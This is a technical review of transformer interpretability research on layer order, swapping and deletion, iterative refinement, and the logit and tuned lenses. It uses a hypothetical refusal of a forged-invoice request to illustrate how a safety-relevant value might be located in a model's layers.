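Shuffling does much less damage when the outer layers stay in place. In *LayerShuffle*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024) shuffled all the layers of a vision transformer, a model that classifies images. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.6% to 0.13%, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reports a smaller drop in a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Across 60 datasets, accuracy averaged 80.6% with the learned order, 65.0% with a shuffled order and 68.2% with the order reversed. Reversing the layers did less harm than shuffling them, the opposite of the result in Llama2.

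Freiberger and colleagues then continued training their vision transformer with a new random layer order for every batch of images. Afterwards it scored 62.8% with its layers in random order and 75.2% in the original order. A second type of vision transformer reached 66.6% and 76.6%. So a network can learn to work with its layers in any order, though its normal performance drops.

The layers still differed from one another, however. A layer tended to contribute more near its original position than far from it, and its outputs changed with its position. A variant that also had to predict each layer's position from the layer's output was right 99.99% of the time. The same weights can therefore do different things at different depths. If this happens in a language model, a layer that contributes to refusals in its usual place might do almost nothing elsewhere.

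How a model is trained also affects how well it tolerates swaps. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) swapped neighbouring blocks of one, two, four or eight layers in language models with 1.7 billion parameters. Swapping single layers did little harm except near the input. Swapping larger blocks quickly broke the conventionally trained model, so harmless swaps between neighbouring layers don't guarantee that a whole region can be rearranged. Two other models, which the researchers had grown from shallow ones by repeatedly inserting copies of layers in the middle during training, tolerated large swaps better.

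At the other extreme, the order of layers can determine what a model does. Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Library of Layers (LoL)*, built a transformer in which a small router chooses, at each of 16 middle steps, which layer from a shared library to run next. They trained it to solve sudoku puzzles by five different strategies and gave only the router information about which strategy to use. When they later removed this information and forced the model to follow the sequence of layers typical of one strategy, it used that strategy almost every time. Forcing a sequence also controlled the order in which a model explored a maze. A forced sequence fixes which layers run and how strongly each one counts, as well as their order, so order alone may not fully explain these results. But someone who inspected the layers one by one, without knowing the sequence, could miss what determines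 the model's strategy.

### Replacement against interchange

Copying the centre layer over a whole stretch of layers is a crude test of whether two layers do the same job. Garcia tested layers in pairs, using two methods. Replacement overwrites one layer's weights with a copy of the other's, so one computation is lost and the other runs twice. Interchange swaps the two layers' weights, so both computations still run, but in a different order.

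To measure the damage, Garcia compared next-token predictions before and after each change, using the KL divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the intact and altered models give to token $i$. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. If the intact model gives two tokens 50% each and the altered one gives them 71% and 29%, the divergence is about 0.10. The interchange distance between layers $i$ and $j$ is the average divergence over a set of prompts after the swap. Replacement can go in two directions, since either layer can overwrite the other, and the replacement distance is the average divergence for the worse direction.

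GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers form 276 pairs. On 100 prompts, 98 pairs had a replacement distance below 0.10, and 18 of those were below 0.05. Nine of the ten closest pairs were within layers 4 to 8. Every pair that included the first or last layer had a distance above 2, far above the rest. So some middle layers in this model can nearly replace one another, at least in pairs, which the copying experiment on Llama could not have shown. But their weights are not similar in the same way. Averaging the weights of layers 4 and 5, the closest pair, raised perplexity by 677%.

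The two tests largely agree in GPT-2, but their results diverge during training in the Pythia models. Garcia subtracted the interchange distance from the replacement distance for each pair of neighbouring layers and averaged the results. In Pythia-410M this average gap grew from 0.035 before training to 0.263 at the end, and in Pythia-1.4B from 0.034 to 0.403, though not steadily. The gap varied widely between pairs. In the larger model, the median at the end was only 0.067, but a few pairs had gaps above 1. Training seems to make some layers much harder to replace with a copy of their neighbour than to swap with it.

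Two models of about the same size gave very different results. In Qwen3-8B, Garcia tested 102 pairs of layers up to three places apart. Of these, 18 had an interchange distance below 0.10, but none had a replacement distance that low. Swapping layers 25 and 26 gave an interchange distance of 0.056, while overwriting one with the other gave a replacement distance of 0.334. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 31 neighbouring pairs had an interchange distance below 0.10, and 27 had a replacement distance below 0.05.

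Garcia then used each distance to choose layers for deletion, on the reasoning that a pair of similar layers might need only one of them. The increases in perplexity were:

| Layers deleted | Chosen by | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Interchange | 10.2% | 40.3% |
| 3 | Replacement | 48.1% | 39.1% |
| 5 | Interchange | 45.4% | 85.0% |
| 5 | Replacement | 116.5% | 84.7% |

In Qwen, the choice of test matters a great deal, and deleting three random layers (17.2%) did less harm than deleting three chosen by the replacement test. In Llama, layers chosen by either test did the same harm as three random ones (40.4%). Llama's layers look the most alike by both measures, yet deleting three of them did far more harm than the best choice in Qwen. As with two copies of A, the fact that one layer can replace another doesn't mean the network can do without either.

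These distances warrant caution because they are averages over a limited set of prompts, and an average can hide large effects. Layers 4 and 6 of GPT-2 Medium had an average replacement distance of 0.042, but on one prompt the divergence reached 1.00. Garcia also used fewer and shorter prompts for Llama than for Qwen and tested different sets of pairs. Interchange can also do more harm than replacement. In small models that Garcia trained from scratch, interchange typically did less harm than replacement for neighbouring layers but more for layers three places apart.

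Some of the reported figures conflict. The paper puts every pair involving GPT-2 Medium's last layer above 2, which includes the last two layers, but also reports that the first two layers are the only neighbouring pair above 0.10. For layers 4 and 5, it gives 0.036 as the worse of the two directions and 0.001 as their average, but if neither value is negative, the average must be at least 0.018. These conflicts might affect the exact distances in GPT-2, but they don't affect the contrast between the two tests.

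### Testing for a value in one layer

Suppose that only layer 20 of a 40-layer model writes the signal to refuse when a user asks for a forged invoice. Earlier layers detect the request and later layers turn the signal into words, but the weights that connect the detected request to the refusal signal are all in layer 20.

If an auditor swaps layers 20 and 21, the model may well keep refusing, because layer 20 still runs and writes its signal. That would show only that refusing doesn't depend on which of the two runs first, not that layer 21 shares the value or that the value is spread over both. If the refusals stop, layer 21 may depend on reading layer 20's signal, or its correction may have disrupted layer 20's input. In either case, the swap doesn't show which layer holds the value. Refusals might also be as sensitive to order as arithmetic if the model has to work out that a request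 is fraudulent before it can refuse.

If no later layer made up for the loss, deleting layer 20 would stop the refusals whether that layer writes the refusal signal or only prepares the input for the layer that does. A deletion can therefore show that refusing depends on a layer, but not what the layer contributes.

Overwriting layer 20 with a copy of layer 21 also removes the signal. If the model still refuses, either layer 21 can perform the same function or refusal never depended on layer 20 alone. If it stops refusing, the cause could be the loss of layer 20 or the second run of layer 21, so the auditor would need to compare the result with simply deleting layer 20.

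Overwriting layer 21 with a copy of layer 20 is perhaps more informative. The supposed source of the refusals then runs twice, so the model might start to refuse borderline or harmless requests as well. An increase in this specific behaviour would be harder to explain as general damage than a loss would be. If refusals did not increase, that would prove little, since the second copy might add nothing once the signal is already in the residual stream.

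In each case the auditor would have to count refusals directly, on both requests for forged invoices and ordinary requests, because KL divergence averaged over general text, like perplexity, can miss a change in a rare behaviour.

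## Iterative refinement as a claim about what layers compute

Deleting, swapping and overwriting layers shows how much a network depends on them but not what they compute. The usual explanation for why a network tolerates these changes is iterative refinement, meaning that neighbouring layers improve one estimate of the same features instead of each building new ones. If a value worked this way, the signal to refuse a forged invoice might appear faintly in one layer and get clearer over the next ten, so the value would not be located in any single layer.

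### Estimates of the same features

Greff and colleagues stated the idea precisely for image networks, which are divided into a few stages. Blocks within a stage work on vectors of the same size, and a projection changes the size between stages. On their account, each stage has one level of representation. If a stage's first block detects simple shapes, its later blocks keep working on those shapes, and the next stage computes more abstract features.

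Let $A_i$ be the value that feature $i$ is converging to for a given image $x$, and $a_i^k$ the estimate after block $k$. The condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[a_i^k - A_i\big] = 0$$

The error can be large for any one image but averages zero over all of them. Because this holds after every block, each block's correction must also average zero. The estimate improves only if the spread of the errors also shrinks.

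Greff and colleagues checked this on a 50-layer residual network with 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In the first three of its four stages, the average error was close to zero and the standard deviation fell from block to block. The last stage, which has three blocks and is nearest the network's decision, fitted poorly because its estimates were systematically too low. They call this a probable weak link in the architecture, but the hypothesis could equally be at fault.

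The shrinking spread is also weaker evidence than it looks. $A_i$ is unknown, so the test needs a substitute, and the obvious one is the stage's final output. Suppose each block only added independent random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Three blocks before the end, the difference between a feature and its final value would be the sum of three noise terms, with mean 0 and variance 3. The variance would then fall to 2, 1 and 0 over the remaining blocks, so the blocks would pass both parts of the test without refining anything.

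### Corrections as gradient steps

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, defined refinement by its effect on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Write $\mathcal{L}(x_l)$ for the loss if the network's final classifier read $x_l$ directly. When the corrections are small,

$$\mathcal{L}(x_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(x_i) + \sum_{l=i}^{L-1} f_l(x_l)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x_l)}{\partial x_l}$$

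Training lowers the left-hand side, so it favours corrections that make the products on the right negative. Such a correction moves the activations in a direction that lowers the loss. Each block then acts like a step of gradient descent, except that it changes the activations for one image rather than the weights.

The approximation is accurate only for small steps. If a stream has one coordinate, currently 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(x-3)^2$, the gradient is $-2$. The predicted decrease in loss from a correction of 0.5 is 1, close to the true decrease of 0.875. With a correction of 5, the predicted decrease is 10, but the loss rises by 2.5 because the step overshoots the minimum at 3.

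Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the angle between correction and gradient in four image networks. On average, every block's correction pointed in a direction that lowers the loss, most clearly in later blocks. In the two networks with no extra convolution layers between stages, the first block made a correction up to twice as long as its input, and deleting it severely damaged performance. Most later blocks made small changes, and deleting any one of them had little effect. The researchers conclude that early blocks tend to learn new representations and later ones refine them. The late blocks mostly corrected predictions for borderline images, whose classification would flip if a probability changed by less than 10%.

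If the late blocks all performed the same refinement, one set of weights should work for all of them. Sharing weights between blocks without other changes made the activations explode and the network overfit, though known techniques reduced the problem.

This definition is looser than Greff's. A layer that is the first to detect a forged signature, and so makes the right answer more likely, lowers the loss by adding a new feature. A layer's update can therefore count as refining the prediction even when it introduces the feature that a safety researcher is looking for.

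### The two halves of Llama

The most detailed evidence for language models comes from Csordás and colleagues, who mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, usually on ten problems from GSM8K. They first divided the length of each layer's correction by the length of the stream. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers.

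They also measured the cosine similarity between the correction and the stream:

$$\cos\theta_l = \frac{(a_l+m_l)\cdot x_l}{\|a_l+m_l\|\,\|x_l\|}$$

A similarity near zero suggests that the layer writes something new, a negative one that it erases existing content, and a positive one that it strengthens that content. After a short run of positive values near the start, layers mostly erased until around the middle of the network and mostly strengthened after that. Csordás and colleagues warn that the measure can mislead when a correction combines these effects. If the stream is $(4,0)$, a correction of $(1,1)$ has a similarity of 0.71 and looks like strengthening, although it also writes to the second coordinate, which was empty.

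Next they skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much every later layer's correction changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later corrections a good deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less, even though the late layers were about as important for the prediction. So the late layers seem to make useful contributions that depend little on one another.

In a variant of the experiment, they skipped a layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on them, except for a few layers at the very top. This means that the information later tokens take from the internal state of earlier ones comes mostly from the first half of the layers. But the text in this experiment was fixed. When a model writes its own text, late layers help choose each token, which the model then reads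 back. A late layer that changes the first word of a reply from "Sorry" to "Sure" could therefore change the rest of the reply.

If layers build on one another's results, a model should use more of them on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues tested this by averaging the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its effect on later tokens. Using 20 examples per level, they found that this average did not increase with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question chained together.

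Their last test compared two separately trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B with 48. They trained a linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. They infer that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more, smaller steps. The maps show that the two models hold similar information at similar relative depths, but they are weaker evidence about how each model computes it. Anything that only the large model represents would be in the part the maps fail to predict.

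### How deep is the effective depth?

Researchers call the point where a model stops building features and starts refining its prediction its effective depth. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, put numbers on it in three ways. One is the layer where the cosine similarity turns from negative to positive. The others decode a prediction from each layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate stream. They mark where the KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and where the overlap between the two lists of top five tokens first exceeds 0.3. On GSM8K the base models gave these results, as a share of total depth:

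| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | KL divergence halves | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 61% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 73% | 91% | 94% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the share stays about the same as models grow. The cosine results on HellaSwag, which run from 58% to 69%, support this, but the GSM8K results support it less well. They also found no consistent increase in models trained to reason at length, which suggests that those models improve by writing more rather than by computing more deeply for each token. Models did not reliably use more layers on harder tasks, although in all six of the 14B and 32B models the cosine turned positive at a later layer on at least one of two mathematics sets than on HellaSwag. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the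 measures can be unstable. For one small reasoning model, the KL measure gave layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on competition mathematics.

In tests of Qwen3 on agent tasks, *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) puts the cosine change at 40–42% of depth and the two logit-lens changes at 92–98%. The gap between these measures matters more for finding a value than the exact figures do. About half the network lies in that gap, and calling all of it refinement assumes that a layer that strengthens the stream on average isn't also writing something small and new.

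There is also some evidence that models use more depth for harder problems. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories and asked how two people were related, a task with a known number of steps and a one-token answer. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier when the problem took few steps than when it took many. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Fine-tuning on the task made the effect clearer, especially when the training did not try to preserve general language ability. Csordás and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of an answer, which could have hidden an effect on the few hard ones if most were easy.

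Curth and colleagues also found that in almost all models the final layers made the prediction less certain, moving probability away from the family words. If this is refinement, the layers are refining the probabilities rather than moving steadily towards one answer.

### Refining or averaging

Layers could make small, similar corrections without refining the output of earlier layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities: layers might build increasingly abstract features, follow a smooth path towards an answer, or each supply a noisy version of the same contribution, so that the errors partly cancel.

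In Pythia-410M, 99.6% of tokens received small and fairly even updates across the middle layers, and in deeper Pythia models each update was smaller. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models don't use depth mainly to build increasingly abstract representations. If the layers followed a smooth path, each update should also resemble the one before. In Pythia, neighbouring updates pointed in largely unrelated directions, which favours the averaging explanation. Image classifiers seem to be different. *Residual Alignment* (Li and Papyan, 2023) found that the successive states for one image are equally spaced along a straight line, and that this pattern disappears without skip connections.

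Averaging also predicts that the part of the loss due to depth should fall in inverse proportion to depth. If each layer's error is independent and has variance 1, the average over 24 layers has variance 1/24, and over 48 layers 1/48. Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 results from Chinchilla, a family of language models of many sizes, and found that this part of the loss falls as 1 over depth to the power $1.2 \pm 0.3$, which is consistent with the predicted power of 1. They also showed in small artificial networks that smooth refinement can produce the same law under some conditions, so the case for averaging rests largely on the unrelated directions.

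If a network computed a value by averaging across layers, the value would not be located in any single layer. Many layers would each supply a noisy version of it, and deleting one would make the model slightly less reliable. But these results describe average behaviour on ordinary text, and Liu and colleagues say that different regimes coexist, so a few layers could still compute a rarely used value together in a quite different way.

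### Circuits and features that arrive late

Interpretability researchers have found many circuits, sets of components that do a particular job together, with later ones using what earlier ones wrote. The standard example is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a text mentions "Mr Harlow" and later reaches "Mr" again. An early head has marked "Harlow" as the token that followed "Mr". A later head, working at the second "Mr", finds that mark and raises the score of "Harlow". The two heads do different jobs in a fixed order, and the stream contains no rough version of the mark for the early head to refine.

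Csordás and colleagues found signs of such mechanisms in the same Llama model. They subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer in turn, without letting the change spread further. A few pairs stood out because the later layer depended directly on the earlier one, and some of these pairs were far apart.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) gives causal evidence for separate steps. While a model answered a multiple-choice exam question, the researchers replaced its stream at one layer with the stream from a question about whether a text was positive or negative. After an early replacement, the model still answered A, B, C or D. After a late one, it answered "positive" or "negative". By then the kind of answer was already settled in the stream, and only the choice between options remained. The paper describes the process as guessing and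 then refining, but refining often means replacing the guess, since about 80% of the most common early guesses don't survive to the last layer.

To test whether later layers contain features that earlier ones lack, researchers train sparse autoencoders on different layers and match the resulting dictionaries of features. Each dictionary is a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once, that together approximate the layer's activations. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which most features in the residual stream changed little from layer to layer. In models of gene activity, however, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that only 2–3% of features match one in the next layer. Some of this disagreement may come from the method, since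 two separately trained dictionaries can divide the same activity differently.

The features that persist most may be the least relevant to values. According to *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), the most stable features in language models overwhelmingly stand for single tokens, such as the names "Matt" and "Scott". *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) describes a similar split in an image network, where skip connections carry simple features nearly unchanged from about the third block onward, while the network builds complex features gradually. Recognising a fraudulent request is presumably complex in this sense.

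Rezaei Balef and colleagues call the circuit and refinement hypotheses non-competing, which seems right. Greff's original proposal already had stages, with refinement inside each one. A transformer has no projections to mark where a stage ends, but in Llama building happens mostly in the first half and sharpening mostly in the second. Refinement is false as an account of every layer in a language model, but it has good support as an account of much of the second half. A value that depends on recognising a situation would then need specific computation in the first half, and late layers might only strengthen the result. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments used mathematics, exam questions and ordinary text and did not test values.

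### Networks that refine by design

A looped transformer runs the same few layers several times, so every pass uses the same weights. Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained a single looped layer to make predictions from tables of data, and it performed about as well as a six-layer model while using only 20% as many parameters.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studied four looped language models. In three of them, as the loop repeated, the stream settled into a fixed cycle of states, one for each layer, so each layer eventually received almost the same input on every pass. Within a pass, the layers often went through stages like those of an ordinary transformer, and the next pass repeated them. So these models refine the stream from pass to pass and also have stages within each pass.

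Three of the four models also feed the original input back in on every pass, which helps the loop to settle. A one-number version shows why:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + e$$

With $e=1$ the state approaches 2 from any starting point, and its distance from 2 halves on each pass. For the corresponding linear part of a Llama model converted to loop, Blayney and colleagues measured a factor of 0.48. The fourth model, Ouro, never settled, and its stages drifted when it ran for more passes than in training. *Solve the Loop* (2026) gives the loss of accuracy in such extra passes as one reason to build models that iterate until the state stops changing.

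In a looped model, the claim that a value is in layer 3 could refer to the layer's weights, which run on every pass, or to what the layer does on one particular pass. Editing the weights changes every pass, but steering can be applied on one pass or on all of them. In the one-number example, adding 1 to the state once changes it by only 1/256 after eight more passes, while adding 1 on every pass moves the resting point from 2 to 4. If real loops behave similarly, a researcher who steers only once might wrongly conclude that a direction has no influence on the model.

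### Changing the sum itself

Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones. If the rows of $X_l$ are the streams, the update is

$$X_{l+1} = H_{\text{res}}X_l + H_{\text{post}}^{\top} f_l(H_{\text{pre}}X_l)$$

Here $H_{\text{pre}}$ combines the streams into one vector for the layer to read, $H_{\text{post}}$ distributes the layer's correction across the streams, and $H_{\text{res}}$ mixes the streams with one another. Unrestricted mixing made training unstable, so *mHC* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) requires the entries of $H_{\text{res}}$ to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one.

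This restriction preserves more of the ordinary residual network than the formula suggests. Because the columns sum to one, mixing doesn't change the total $s_l$ of all the streams, and

$$s_{l+1} = s_l + c_l\, f_l(H_{\text{pre}}X_l)$$

where $c_l$ is the sum of the entries of $H_{\text{post}}$. The total is still a running sum with one correction per layer. Differences between streams are less durable. If two streams each keep 90% of their own content and take 10% of the other's, the difference between them shrinks by a fifth at every layer, and after ten layers about 11% of it is left unless some layer writes it again.

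Someone looking for a value in such a model has to ask which stream carries it as well as which layers write it. In their four-stream model, Peng and colleagues found two streams that could largely stand in for each other. With both blanked, restoring one undid 75% of the damage and restoring the other undid 81%. They found no case where the model needed both streams of a pair. They tested general prediction in a model with 781 million parameters, so a value could behave differently. A designer might also try to give a value its own stream. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) describes assigning different training objectives to different streams, though mixing between streams would make the objectives harder to keep separate.

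Attention Residuals, which Kimi developed and used in its K3 model, drop the equal-weighted sum. In the notation of *Depth Memory*, layer $l$ reads

$$\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i$$

where $v_0$ is the token's starting vector, each later $v_i$ is the output of an earlier layer, and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ are positive and sum to one. The weights depend on the token and on a query that each layer learns. Deleting a layer then has a side effect that it doesn't have in a plain sum. If a layer reads three sources with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and someone removes the middle one, the other two rise to about 0.71 and 0.29. Results about deletion in ordinary transformers may not hold here.

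The weights also make a layer's role easier to trace. In a plain residual stream, every later layer receives layer 20's correction mixed in with all the others. With Attention Residuals, layer 35 might give layer 20's output most of the weight while layer 36 gives it almost none, and a researcher can see these weights for each token. The weights don't show what a layer does with its input, so the researcher would still have to intervene to connect layer 20 with refusals.

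Large released models now use both designs. *Motif 3* (2026), like *DeepSeek-V4*, describes a model with hyper-connections, and *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) combines hyper-connections with looping. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a less resource-intensive version of Attention Residuals that groups layers into blocks of four. Later blocks can give each earlier block a different weight but receive only the sum of its layers' outputs, so these weights could at best trace a value to a group of four layers.

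## What the logit lens reads and what it misses

Much of the evidence that late layers refine a prediction comes from the logit lens, which decodes a prediction from a network's intermediate layers. Belrose and colleagues credit it to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who introduced it in 2020 using GPT-2. It requires no training, so anyone with a model's weights can apply it.

To read the stream after layer $l$, take the vector $x_{l+1}$ at the token of interest. Apply the normalisation that the network normally uses only at the very end, multiply by the output matrix, and turn the scores into probabilities:

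$$\text{LogitLens}(x_{l+1}) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{Norm}(x_{l+1})\,W_{\text{out}}\big)$$

The network's real prediction is

$$\text{softmax}\Big(\text{Norm}\Big(x_{l+1}+\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} f_k(x_k)\Big)W_{\text{out}}\Big)$$

The lens leaves out the sum, so using it amounts to deleting every later layer at once.

Suppose a user asks a five-layer model for a forged invoice, and the model is about to write the first word of its reply. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the vocabulary has three tokens, the stream has three coordinates, and the output matrix doubles each coordinate to give one token's score. After layer 0 the stream is (3, 1, 0). Dividing by its root mean square, about 1.83, gives (1.64, 0.55, 0), and doubling gives scores of 3.29, 1.10 and 0. The softmax converts these scores into the probabilities in the first row of the table.

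| After layer | Stream | "The" | "Sure" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1, 0) | 87% | 10% | 3% |
| 1 | (2, 2, 0) | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| 2 | (2, 3, 1) | 26% | 64% | 10% |
| 3 | (2, 3, 5) | 12% | 22% | 66% |
| 4 (output) | (1, 2, 7) | 5% | 8% | 87% |

The table shows that "Sure" would have been the most likely word if layers 3 and 4 had added nothing. It doesn't show that the model was going to comply until layer 3 intervened. Layer 1 might already have detected the fraud and recorded it in a fourth coordinate that the output matrix ignores, and layer 3 might have responded to that record. The extra coordinate would rescale all the scores by the same factor, so "Sure" would still come first after layer 2, even though layer 1 had already started the computation that led to the refusal.

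### The tuned lens

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. On a sample passage, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. The lens also systematically favours some tokens. For GPT-Neo, the KL divergence between the lens's average prediction over many texts and the model's average final prediction was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the divergence between the average final predictions of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size was 0.0068 bits.

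They suggest two causes. The corrections from later layers may not average zero, in which case leaving them out removes something the output matrix relies on. The network may also represent the same information along different directions at different depths. Their tuned lens corrects for both:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(x_{l+1}) = \text{LogitLens}(x_{l+1}A_l + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ stands in for the average missing correction, and the matrix $A_l$ converts layer $l$'s directions into those the output matrix uses. Training adjusts both, separately for each layer, so that the lens's prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. A matrix and vector trained for one layer usually worked at nearby layers too, with a modest loss of accuracy, which fits the evidence that neighbouring layers represent information in a common way.

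The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it can correctly predict the reply at an early layer without showing that the model has settled on it by then. In the example, layers 3 and 4 together add (−1, −1, 6). If they did this on nearly every input, the tuned lens would store the addition in $b_l$ and show "Sorry" after layer 2. If they did it only for fraudulent requests, $A_l$ could learn to turn the record of fraud into "Sorry". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports this kind of failure on prompts that require unstated intermediate steps, where the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output and miss the steps.

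Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's prediction, then removed the same directions from the model's stream. They removed a direction by setting the stream's component along it to its average value. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. But even the directions that least affected the lens had some effect on the model, so the model was also using information that the lens barely used.

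In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they took the ten directions that most affected the lens's prediction and replaced the residual stream's content along them with content from another text. The lens's prediction and the model's tended to shift in the same way. The agreement was closer in later layers, and somewhat closer for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

### Early guesses and late commitments

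Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to study how predictions develop in four language models. They cut Wikipedia passages off at random points and recorded the top prediction after every layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of top predictions after the first layer but only about a third of the final ones. The researchers interpret the early predictions as statistical guesses that favor common words because early layers have gathered little context. Articles first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. When Pythia recalled a fact three tokens long, the first token emerged around layer 27 of 32, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

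But the guesses could come from the tuned lens rather than the model. The logit lens shows the reverse pattern in early layers, where rare tokens dominate. If a tuned lens could read nothing useful in an early stream, it would do best by predicting each token at its overall frequency, which it could store in $b_l$. Gupta and colleagues point out that the tuned lens's average probabilities match the model's final ones, but a lens that had learned only overall frequencies would match them too. In a better test, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to its training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers. This makes a simple training bias less likely, but it doesn't show that later layers use the early guess.

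*The Hard Decision Layer* describes something more abrupt. In it, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) applied the logit lens to four models answering multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of four datasets, and ranked only the four answer letters at each layer. They define the hard decision layer as the one where the letter the model finally chooses makes its largest average gain in rank. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the lens's accuracy changed as follows:

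| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

The layer was the same on all four datasets for Qwen and Mistral, and on three of four for Llama and Granite. Fine-tuning Qwen and Llama with LoRA adapters moved it in only one of eight cases.

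Even in a model that improves steadily, some layer must show the largest gain, so the evidence for a sudden decision is the size of the jump. In Qwen the jump is very large, but Llama's accuracy rose by another 17 points after its decision layer. The jump might also mark where the answer becomes readable as a letter rather than where the model chooses it. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that earlier layers could represent an option in another form, such as "second" instead of "B". When they labelled the options with Roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy rose more gradually, from 27% to 57% and then 77%, which suggests that part of the processing at this layer concerns labels.

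The suddenness doesn't come only from using the logit lens, though. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) used the tuned lens on five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets and also found abrupt rises in the probability of the chosen answer. The rises came at similar layers whether the answer was right or wrong, so an abrupt rise isn't evidence that the answer is correct.

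Gradual refinement and abrupt commitment are compatible. If one word's score relative to its only rival rises steadily from −2 to 2 over five layers, its probability goes from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%, while the top prediction switches once. Averaging over questions can also hide real jumps, because jumps at different layers average into a smooth curve. The tasks also differ, since ordinary text allows thousands of continuations and an exam question allows four. Gupta and colleagues' own results on exam questions already showed two steps, in which the model settled on the kind of answer before choosing between the options.

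Still, Qwen's jump is too large to be an average of many small changes, so most of its answers must have become readable at about the same depth. Earlier layers may have computed the answer in another form, which layer 25 then converted into a letter. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did not test this by deleting the layer. The same uncertainty applies to refusals, because the layer where "Sorry" first becomes the top prediction may only express a decision computed in other layers.

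### Does a running sum justify the lens?

A common defence of the logit lens is that the residual stream is linear. Each layer adds to a running total, so a partial total should approximate the final one. In an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, the computer scientist John Hewitt asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in, and argues that no answer is of much use to researchers.

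Although the stream is the sum of the layers' outputs, adding a vector $v$ after some layer does not simply shift the final stream by $v$, or by some simple function of $v$, because the later corrections change too, just as they do after a deletion. For example, suppose the stream is a single number $x$ and the one remaining layer adds $3\max(0, x-2)$. A stream of 1 ends as 1. Adding 1 before that layer makes it end as 2, and adding 2 makes it end as 6, so doubling the added vector makes its effect five times as large.

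Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is linear in the same trivial sense, because its current state is also a weighted sum of all its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the latest and zero on the rest. The architecture would guarantee valid intermediate predictions only if the final stream depended linearly on the intermediate one. It doesn't, because each layer applies nonlinear steps after multiplying its input by a matrix. Hewitt concludes that only the lens's results can justify trusting it.

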